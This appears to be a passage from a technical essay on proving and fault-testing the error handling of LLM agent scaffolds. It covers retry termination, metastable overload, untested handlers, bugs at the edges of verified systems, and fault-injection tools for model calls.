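A fairness assumption rules out runs in which something that could happen is put off forever. For the retry loop, the assumption would be that if the scaffold sends the same request infinitely often, at least one attempt succeeds. The loop then terminates, because a run that never ends would contain infinitely many failures and no success. The assumption concerns the provider and the request, and it is false for a revoked key or an altered history that nobody repairs.

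Even where the fairness assumption holds, it sets no time limit, so a run in which the first success is the 10,000th attempt is still fair. The operator's second property doesn't need the assumption, because a task may also close as "failed". Proving that every task ends as "done" does require fairness or a stronger assumption, because no scaffold can force a service to answer.

Failures tend to cluster, so a proof that replaces fairness with a probability should not assume that attempts are independent. If each attempt fails 2% of the time and failures are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If the 2% consists entirely of long outages, three attempts within a minute will nearly always fail or succeed together, and the probability that all three fail is close to 2%, or 20,000 in a million.

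A mixture of independent failures and outages is more realistic, and even a small share of outages causes most of the failures that remain after retries. Suppose the service is down 0.1% of the time and, when it is up, each attempt fails independently 1.9% of the time. A single attempt still fails about 2% of the time. The probability that all three attempts fail is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.019³, or about 1,007 in a million. Outages account for 1,000 of those 1,007 failures. More attempts in quick succession can reduce only the other 7, while waiting longer between attempts can also reduce the 1,000 caused by outages.

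The calculation looks even less believable for the nested retries, because a single outage that outlasts them is enough to make all 27 attempts fail. If the attempts were independent, the probability of all 27 failing would be about 1 in 10^46.

### The 4/δ bound

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that a retry loop without a limit will finish. In the system it describes, a language model produces code and other material that a formal verifier checks. The system runs four stages in order: generating the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and proving the required properties with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the system repeats the stage if the attempt fails.

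To derive the bound, let *m* be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The process always makes a first attempt, which fails with probability 1 − δ, leaving the process where it started. So *m* = 1 + (1 − δ)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/δ. Four stages therefore take 4/δ attempts on average, or eight when δ = 0.5. For any δ above zero, the process also finishes with probability one.

The result assumes that δ is above zero for the task and stays the same however many attempts have failed. The first assumption fails if the program can't meet its specification, since no number of attempts will then produce a proof. The second fails if a model repeats its mistakes.

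The evidence for δ doesn't settle either point. Dantas and colleagues take values between 0.36 and 0.88 from other papers, such as 0.479 for Baldur, a system that writes whole proofs. These are success rates for single attempts across many tasks. A rate of 0.5 could mean that every task has an even chance on each attempt, or that half the tasks always succeed and the other half never do. The formula gives eight attempts in both cases, but in the second case half the tasks run forever.

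Less extreme differences between tasks matter too. If δ is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, the average is again 0.5. The easy tasks take 4.4 attempts and the hard ones 40, so the mean is about 22 instead of eight.

Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials that match the theory closely. For δ = 0.1, for example, the average was 39.876 attempts against a predicted 40. But the trials involved no language model or verifier. Each one added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution assumed in the theory, and the whole set took about a tenth of a second of computing time. The trials therefore check the formula against a simulation built on the same assumptions, and don't test whether real attempts behave this way. They leave tests with real APIs to future work. Dantas and colleagues also acknowledge that δ may drift, and suggest measuring the recent success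 rate and resetting the model's context if that rate falls below 0.3.

Their paper also includes a bound on unusually long runs, intended for setting timeouts, but it is wrong. Under this bound, the probability of needing more than *k* attempts is at most α(1 − δ)^*k* for a constant α. With δ = 0.5, their formula gives α = 8 if we measure the matrix by its largest row sum, so the probability of needing more than 20 attempts should be at most 8/2^20, or about 8 in a million. The true probability is that of getting at most three heads in 20 coin tosses, which is 1,351/2^20, or about 1,290 in a million. A timeout based on the bound would fire far more often than planned. The bound leaves out the number of ways to spread up to three successes among the failures, which grows with *k*, so no constant α is large enough.

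### Overload that retries keep going

Retries can also raise the probability that an attempt fails. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. During a short fault, every call fails and its client makes three attempts, so the load rises to 1,800 requests a second. When the fault ends, the service is still overloaded. Many requests wait in its queue until their clients give up and send them again, so the service uses capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for. With 27 attempts per call, the load could reach 16,200 requests a second.

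Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback effect keeps it there after the trigger is gone. Retries are a common feedback effect. To recover, operators often have to cut the load well below what the system handled before the fault.

Longer pauses between attempts spread out a sudden burst, but they may not lower the average load if new calls keep arriving at the same rate. Each failing call still makes three attempts, so the average load during a long fault is still 1,800 requests a second. To lower it, clients have to make fewer attempts. AWS's *Retries*, the documentation for a preview version of its Python SDK, describes a strategy that combines growing, randomly varied pauses with a token bucket, a shared allowance that retries draw on. When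 the bucket is empty, the client stops retrying.

With such an allowance, the number of attempts for one task depends on how many other tasks have failed recently, so a verifier that examines a single task can't calculate it. The verifier can treat it as a demonic choice of any number from one to three. The termination proof and the cost bound then still hold, because both use only the maximum. A claim that every task gets three attempts does not hold, and neither does any estimate of the success rate based on that claim.

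## Proving and testing the error handlers

When the last permitted retry fails, the scaffold runs its error handler, which is code that runs only when a call ends without a complete response. The handler rarely runs in normal operation, so a fault in it can stay hidden for a long time. Proofs often don't cover it either.

### How a handler escapes a proof

Suppose a developer adds this handler to the five-line scaffold:

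```
record(task, "open")
try:
    r = call(model, task, tools)
catch e:
    log(e)
    return
handle(r)
```

`handle(r)` still closes the task, but after an exception the program only logs a line and returns, which leaves the task open.

If the call never fails in the formal model, a verifier accepts this program. The handler has to work for every outcome in `Exc(q)`, the set of outcomes the call may raise as exceptions. If that set is empty, any handler meets the requirement, even one that deletes the whole task list.

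A quick way to check whether a proof covers an error handler is to insert `assert false` as the handler's first line. The assertion fails on any run that reaches it, so the verifier should reject the program. If the verifier still accepts the program, no run in the formal model reaches the handler, and the proof doesn't establish anything about the handler's behavior.

A handler can also be part of the code that the proof trusts. Many verification tools let a developer write a contract for a function and mark its body as trusted. The tool then relies on the contract without checking the body. Developers might well do this for a wrapper around a model API:

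```
function ask(q):          # trusted: always returns a string
    try:
        return text(call(q))
    catch e:
        return ""
```

The contract is true as long as the call ends and `text` works on every response. The wrapper turns an outage into an empty string, so no exception can reach the scaffold, and a proof that assumes arbitrary strings seems justified. But the faulty review step described earlier merged every change whose reply didn't contain "REJECT", so with this wrapper it would merge every change while the API was down.

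### Following the paths from a call

To find handlers that the proof doesn't cover, a reviewer can start at each model call and go through every outcome other than a complete response. For each outcome, the reviewer writes down the first code that runs, then follows it until the task closes or the program exits. The search has to include calls outside the main loop, such as one that summarizes a long conversation.

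For a scaffold that uses `ask` and runs in a job queue, the list might begin like this:

| What happens | First code that runs | Where that code is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 529, with retries left | retry loop | SDK | another request |
| 529, with no retries left | `catch` in `ask` | wrapper | an empty string |
| Classifier refusal without content | `text` in `ask` | wrapper | probably an empty string |
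| Output limit reached | `text` in `ask` | wrapper | part of an answer |
| Silence, with no deadline | none | nowhere | an open task |
| Scaffold crashes during the call | restart policy | job queue | the task starts again |

The proof covers none of the code in this list. Its owner can move the code into the proof, test it, or state the assumption that it works correctly.

Searching for a handler for each outcome reveals the outcomes that have none. It also helps to search backward from each `catch` for an outcome that leads to it. If there isn't one, either the handler is dead code or the outcome list is incomplete.

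### Catastrophic failures in conventional systems

Faulty error handlers have caused serious damage in conventional software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in five data systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Two people examined each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

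In 44 of those 48 cases (92%), the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of 25% of the other failures. The developers had nearly always anticipated the error, since the code checked for all but one.

| What was wrong with the handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| It caught too many kinds of exception and shut the system down | 8% |
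| It contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| It was wrong in a way that any test reaching the code would expose | 23% |
| It was wrong in a more complex way | 34% |

The handler with `log(e)` has the same fault as one that Yuan and colleagues found in the database HBase. HBase was splitting a large region of a table and had already removed the old region's metadata when the file system returned an error. The handler only logged "split failed", so users lost the data. In HDFS, a handler meant for a version mismatch caught every exception and stopped the program, so a brief fault in one central server brought down every data server in the cluster.

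The study sampled reported failures, so the 92% leaves out the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly and isn't the probability that a handler is faulty. Agents may also differ from these systems. Four of the five are written in Java, whose compiler forces developers to handle many exceptions. Python has no such rule, so an agent written in Python may be more likely to have no handler at all.

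Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the handler and working backward to a test that triggers it. Injecting errors from the outside was less promising for the systems they studied, because a rare sequence of events often had to happen first. A scaffold is easier to test, since a test can replace the API and make the first call fail.

They also built Aspirator, a checker that searches Java programs for the three simplest patterns in the table. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. A developer doesn't need to understand the rest of the program to search a scaffold for empty handlers, handlers that only log and handlers marked "TODO".

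### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

A formal proof can remove bugs only from the code it covers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications.

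Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The study covered only three systems, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere. The researchers found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three.

In a scaffold, the shim layer consists of the client library, any wrapper around it and the code that sorts responses into outcomes. Three of the bugs have close counterparts there:

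| Bug in a verified system | Counterpart in a scaffold |
|---|---|
| Verdi assumed that one network read returns a whole request, and failed on partial ones | treating part of a stream as the whole response |
| Verdi took any failure to open its snapshot file to mean that the file didn't exist, and ignored the saved data | treating any API error as an empty reply |
| After Chapar failed to send a large message, a library kept the first part and could join it to the next message | retrying a broken stream without emptying the buffer |

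Verdi's snapshot bug resembles the `ask` wrapper most closely. After the error, the server kept answering requests, but its answers were wrong, as if nothing had been stored before the crash.

One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the IronFleet code that discards duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this and that their definition of correctness didn't include that requirement. A user could still have assumed that it had been proved and relied on it.

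The researchers turned this experiment into a technique called negative testing. A tool disables parts of the program, and the developer checks whether verification then fails. If it doesn't, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification is too weak.

### What the bug studies of agents can't show

It is unclear whether faulty handlers cause as much trouble in agents. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 bug-related posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Their 11 bug types include an unavailable model or service, output that a parser can't read, and logic errors such as a missing guard condition, but there is no type for error handling.

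If an agent crashes because the API is overloaded and the developer wrote no handler, annotators could label the crash an "availability bug" for the overload or a "logic bug" for the missing code. The number of bugs under each label depends on which one they chose. The study labels root causes separately, but "missing flow" covers any required code that a developer left out, and another category combines service downtime with features that an API doesn't support.

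An earlier study, *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents* (2024), is more specific about output. It has one category of defect for agents with no fault-tolerant mechanism for handling what the model returns, and another for problems with calls to the model's API.

Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, examined 5,669 bug reports about five agent frameworks, including LangChain and AutoGen. Causes related to APIs accounted for 25.60% of the reports. The category seems to include misuse of a framework's own functions, so this figure isn't the share caused by failed model calls. The main symptom in 76.00% of the reports was incorrect functionality. Handlers that turn errors into plausible results would produce this symptom, but so would most other bugs.

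Each report in that study has one primary cause and one primary symptom, so the cause label can't record both the original error and a fault in its handler. Yuan and colleagues could separate the two because they reconstructed the whole sequence of events. Reports also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a task that stays open or a tool that runs on half an answer may never be reported. These studies therefore neither support nor contradict the idea that the 2014 results apply to agents. Testing it would require tracing a sample of severe agent failures step by step in the same way.

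### The scaffold with a branch for every outcome

The running example can now have a branch for each outcome:

```
record(task, "open")
try:
    r = call(model, task, tools) within 1800
catch e:
    r = e

match r:
    Complete(out):
        c = single_tool_call(out)
        if c is none:
            final = "closed: failed"
        else:
            assert r is Complete
            try:
                run(c)
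                final = "closed: done"
            catch t:
                final = "closed: failed"
    Refused(out):        final = "closed: declined"
    Truncated(out):      final = "closed: failed"
    Paused(out):         final = "closed: failed"
    Failed(out, error):  final = "closed: failed"
    default:             final = "closed: failed"

record(task, final)
```

The function `single_tool_call` returns a tool call if the output contains exactly one valid call, and `none` otherwise. For a streamed response, `call` returns `Complete` only after the commit point.

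The first handler only stores the exception in `r`, so a refusal reaches the refusal branch whether the library returns it or raises it. The default branch handles the `Unknown` outcome and anything else that doesn't have its own branch.

Several branches do the same thing, but keeping them separate lets a developer change one later without affecting the others.

The first handler also catches every exception, although Yuan and colleagues advise developers to catch only the specific exceptions they expect. In the failures they studied, the harm came from shutting down a whole system after an unexpected exception, whereas this scaffold only closes one task as failed. But a programming mistake inside the `try`, such as a misspelled variable, also looks like a failed call, so a deployed version should log the exception as well.

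### One proof obligation for each branch

The postcondition "the task is closed" is too weak, because a program that recorded every task as failed without ever calling the model would satisfy it. A better postcondition specifies the record for each case: "done" if the tool returned normally, "declined" if `r` is `Refused`, and "failed" otherwise. The assertion before `run(c)` covers the rule about unfinished output.

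The calculation works backward from the last line, which stores `final`. Just before that line, `final` has to contain the right record for the run. This gives eight obligations:

| Branch | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|
| Complete, and the tool returns | `r` is `Complete` before the tool starts, and `final` is "done" |
| Complete, and the tool raises an error | `r` is `Complete` before the tool starts, and `final` is "failed" |
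| Complete, without exactly one valid tool call | no tool ran, and `final` is "failed" |
| Refused | no tool ran, and `final` is "declined" |
| Truncated | no tool ran, and `final` is "failed" |
| Paused | no tool ran, and `final` is "failed" |
| Failed, including a timeout | no tool ran, and `final` is "failed" |
| Default | no tool ran, and `final` is "failed" |

The claim about each branch follows directly from that branch's code. The rule for a call then requires the right record after a timeout and after every outcome that the call may return or raise. Every outcome has a branch, so the condition needed before the call is `true`. The program therefore meets its specification from every starting state, whereas the version without a handler met it from none.

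The proof doesn't depend on the contents of `Ret(q)` and `Exc(q)`, so it still holds if a provider adds a new error or stop reason, as long as the new outcome reaches the scaffold as one returned value or one exception and the sorting code doesn't label it `Complete`.

Negative testing can show whether the specification is strong enough. Removing the first `catch` should make verification fail, because an exception would leave the task open. Moving `Truncated` into the branch for complete responses should make the assertion fail. If the record for refusals is changed to "failed", the program fails verification against the full specification but passes against one that only requires a closed task.

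### When the handler itself fails

The proof assumes that writing a record always succeeds. If the database is down, the last line raises an exception and the task stays open. Another handler around that line wouldn't help, because it would need the same database. If the scaffold's machine crashes, no handler runs.

A second program, called a sweeper, has to close these tasks. It regularly looks for tasks that have been open longer than a set limit and closes them as failed. The limit has to be longer than any normal run. If the model call can take up to 30 minutes and the tool up to 10, a one-hour limit leaves 20 minutes for everything else.

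Two programs can now close the same task, so each should check that the record is still "open" and update it in a single database operation. Otherwise a slow scaffold could overwrite the sweeper's record. The record also doesn't show whether a tool ran before the crash. If the scaffold logs each tool call before it starts, the sweeper can add a note that the call's effects are unknown.

With a sweeper, every task eventually closes if the database eventually recovers and the sweeper keeps running. This claim is weaker than the one about the scaffold alone, but the scaffold's proof assumed that such failures don't happen.

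### When the handler calls the model again

A handler may try a fallback model after a refusal. A developer could write that branch like this:

```
    Refused(out):
        r2 = call(fallback, task, tools) within 1800
        run(single_tool_call(output(r2)))
        final = "closed: done"
```

This brings back both original faults. An exception from the second call skips the closing record, because the first `try` doesn't cover that call. The second response may also be truncated and still contain a valid tool call. A verifier finds both problems if it applies the full rule to every call, including those inside handlers.

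It is safer to choose the model before the `match`, so that the second outcome goes through the same branches as the first:

```
for m in [model, fallback]:
    try:
        r = call(m, task, tools) within 1800
    catch e:
        r = e
    if r is not Refused: break
```

This loop replaces the first `try` in the repaired scaffold. It runs at most twice because the list has two entries. The eight obligations stay the same because they apply to the final value of `r`, whichever model produced it.

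The sweeper needs a change. Two 30-minute calls and a 10-minute tool run add up to 70 minutes, so a sweeper with a one-hour limit could close a task that is still running. The scaffold's proof would not expose this problem, because the sweeper is a separate program.

The operator also has to decide what to record if the first model refuses and the fallback is overloaded. The code above records the task as failed. To record it as declined, the scaffold would have to store the refusal, and the specification would have to change.

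### What the repaired proof still trusts

The proof starts from outcomes that other code has already sorted, so it depends on several components that it doesn't check:

- The provider has to label responses correctly. If a truncated answer arrives as a completed one, the scaffold may run a tool on it.
- The sorting code has to put each response and exception into the right case.
- The deadline has to fire, cover the library's own retries and not block during cancellation.
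- The tool has to end, and the database has to store what the scaffold sends it.
- The verifier itself has to be correct. Two of the bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study could make a verification framework accept incorrect programs.

A developer can shorten this list by verifying the sorting code, which is an ordinary function from a response to an outcome. A verifier can check, for instance, that the function returns `Complete` only for the stop reasons marked complete in the outcome list. The provider's labels remain an assumption, because nobody outside the provider can prove anything about them.

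### Injecting faults at the model call

Fault injection means causing errors on purpose to see how a program responds. It complements a proof because a test can run the real client library, whose behavior the proof only assumes.

A test that replaces the scaffold's `call` function with a fake that raises an error checks only the scaffold's own handler, while one that replaces the HTTP response underneath the library also checks the outcome list. If a 529 should become `Failed` according to the list, but the scaffold receives a normal reply containing error text, the list is wrong even if the task happens to close correctly. PK, the testing toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built, similarly changes the behaviour of the network and file system beneath the shim layer, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

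The streamed call to delete a directory, shown earlier, has seven events. A test can stop the stream after zero to six events and then close the connection, send an error event or send nothing more. In all 21 tests (7 × 3), the tool should not run and the task should close as failed. Shortening the deadline to a few seconds makes the silent tests practical. Two more tests can use invented values, one a stop reason and the other an event type.

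Retries can make an error-handler test pass without testing the handler. The SDK retries up to twice by default, so after one injected 529 it sends a second request, which succeeds, and the handler never runs. The test has to inject three 529s in a row and then confirm that the handler ran.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos for this kind of experiment. It changes the HTTP client of a running agent so that it can alter the model's responses, without any edits to the agent's code. It works with APIs that follow OpenAI's format and has six basic faults:

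- an error, such as an HTTP 500
- a timeout
- an empty response
- a response cut to 30% of its length
- garbled characters
- data in the wrong format

Each of the six faults can affect the text or the tool calls. It can occur once, on every call, on each call with 30% probability, or on the first three calls. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Eight combined scenarios and nine that vary the position of the fault bring the total to 65.

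*Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the AgentChaos project page for version 0.1.0, reports tests of five agent systems with four models. The researchers rebuilt all five systems on Google's ADK framework and kept each system's way of dividing the work, according to the project's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell under injected faults. The averages cover all the fault configurations.

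| Model | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD | MapCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 46.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 46.8 |

MapCoder loses the most with all four models, because it passes its work through a fixed series of agents and a bad response near the start affects everything after it. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models, so the project page's own figures contradict its claim that the systems rank the same with every model. The fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but it was tested on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so its result isn't comparable.

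AgentChaos identifies truncation as the most harmful fault, and existing diagnosis methods rarely recognize it, with an accuracy of 4.3%. The paper's explanation is that agents detect and retry server errors, whereas shortened text looks like valid output. This supports checking the finish reason before using any text, but the basic truncation fault apparently leaves the finish reason unchanged, since a separate combined scenario shortens the text and also sets the finish reason to `length`. If so, even a scaffold that always checks the finish reason couldn't detect the basic fault, and the result describes mislabelled truncation, which is probably much rarer than correctly labelled truncation.

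The design also limits what we can learn about handlers from the results. In a published AgentChaos sample trace, the injected server error reaches the agent as the reply text "[API ERROR] HTTP 500: Internal Server Error." If the error arrives only as text, no exception occurs and the agent's `catch` never runs. Other configurations may behave differently, so an operator should check the trace before counting a handler as tested.

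The success rate also doesn't measure the two properties of the running example. If every call fails, no scaffold can solve the problem, so one that closes the task as failed gets the same score as one that leaves it open. The researchers exclude runs in which the fault never occurred, so the figures measure the damage when a fault occurs, not the average loss in normal service.

### Faults in tools and faults in the model call

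Many fault-injection tools for agents do not inject faults into the model call. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a system that alters the results an agent gets from its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does the same for tools accessed through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface, using a mix of faults based on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into messages between agents and excludes requests to model providers.

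Tool-fault tests mostly check whether the model can recover, because the scaffold can pass a tool's error back to the model. An agent could therefore pass all of these tests without ever running its handler for a failed model call.

Zhou and colleagues' results can still be relevant to truncation. They found that 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate sign of a problem, but the share was 76.2% when only part of a message arrived.

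Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present llmmas-otel, which can inject faults in both places:

| Fault | Tool call | Model call |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | yes | yes |
| Timeout error | yes | yes |
| Malformed response | yes | yes |
| Tool not found | yes | no |
| Rate-limit error | no | yes |
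| Network error | no | yes |

The timeout, rate-limit and network faults raise errors, so they can trigger exception handlers that a fault returned as text would not. The tool has no fault for a refusal or a truncated response at the model call, so an operator would have to add those faults.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only delays. In the software-development system ChatDev, delaying one model call by a second lengthened the whole run by a mean of 48.1 seconds and a median of 13.9. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because the same task can run differently each time. The experiment shows how timing problems can spread, but it isn't evidence about error handlers, because a delayed call still returns.

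### What a proof covers and what a test covers

The proof of the repaired scaffold covers every listed outcome with any content, including combinations that people would be unlikely to test, but it relies on assumptions about the library and the provider. A test checks those assumptions only for the faults it injects, the library version it uses and the path the program takes in that run.

Neither proofs nor tests cover an outcome that nobody listed, and the default branch helps only if that outcome looks like an ordinary response or exception. For example, OpenAI's API can create a second response after an interruption. That response doesn't fit a formal model with one outcome per call, and no test will include it unless someone reads about it or encounters it in production.

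### A checklist for a claimed verification

1. Which outcomes can the component that replaces the model call produce in the proof? If it only returns strings, the proof covers no failed calls.
2. Does verification fail if someone inserts `assert false` at the start of each error handler?
3. Does the specification apply when the program exits with an exception, and does it check the response directly before each tool runs?
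4. Does the proof show that every task ends, or only that the result is right if it ends? If it shows that every task ends, which deadline does it rely on?
5. Which functions does the proof trust, and do any of them contain retries, fallbacks or error handling?
6. Can an unknown outcome ever lead to a tool call?
7. What closes the task if the handler fails or the scaffold crashes?
8. Does verification fail if someone removes a handler or swaps two of the final records?
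9. Has anyone injected each listed outcome beneath the client library and confirmed that the right handler ran?
10. Which provider, model and library version does the outcome list describe, and does the deployed program still use them?
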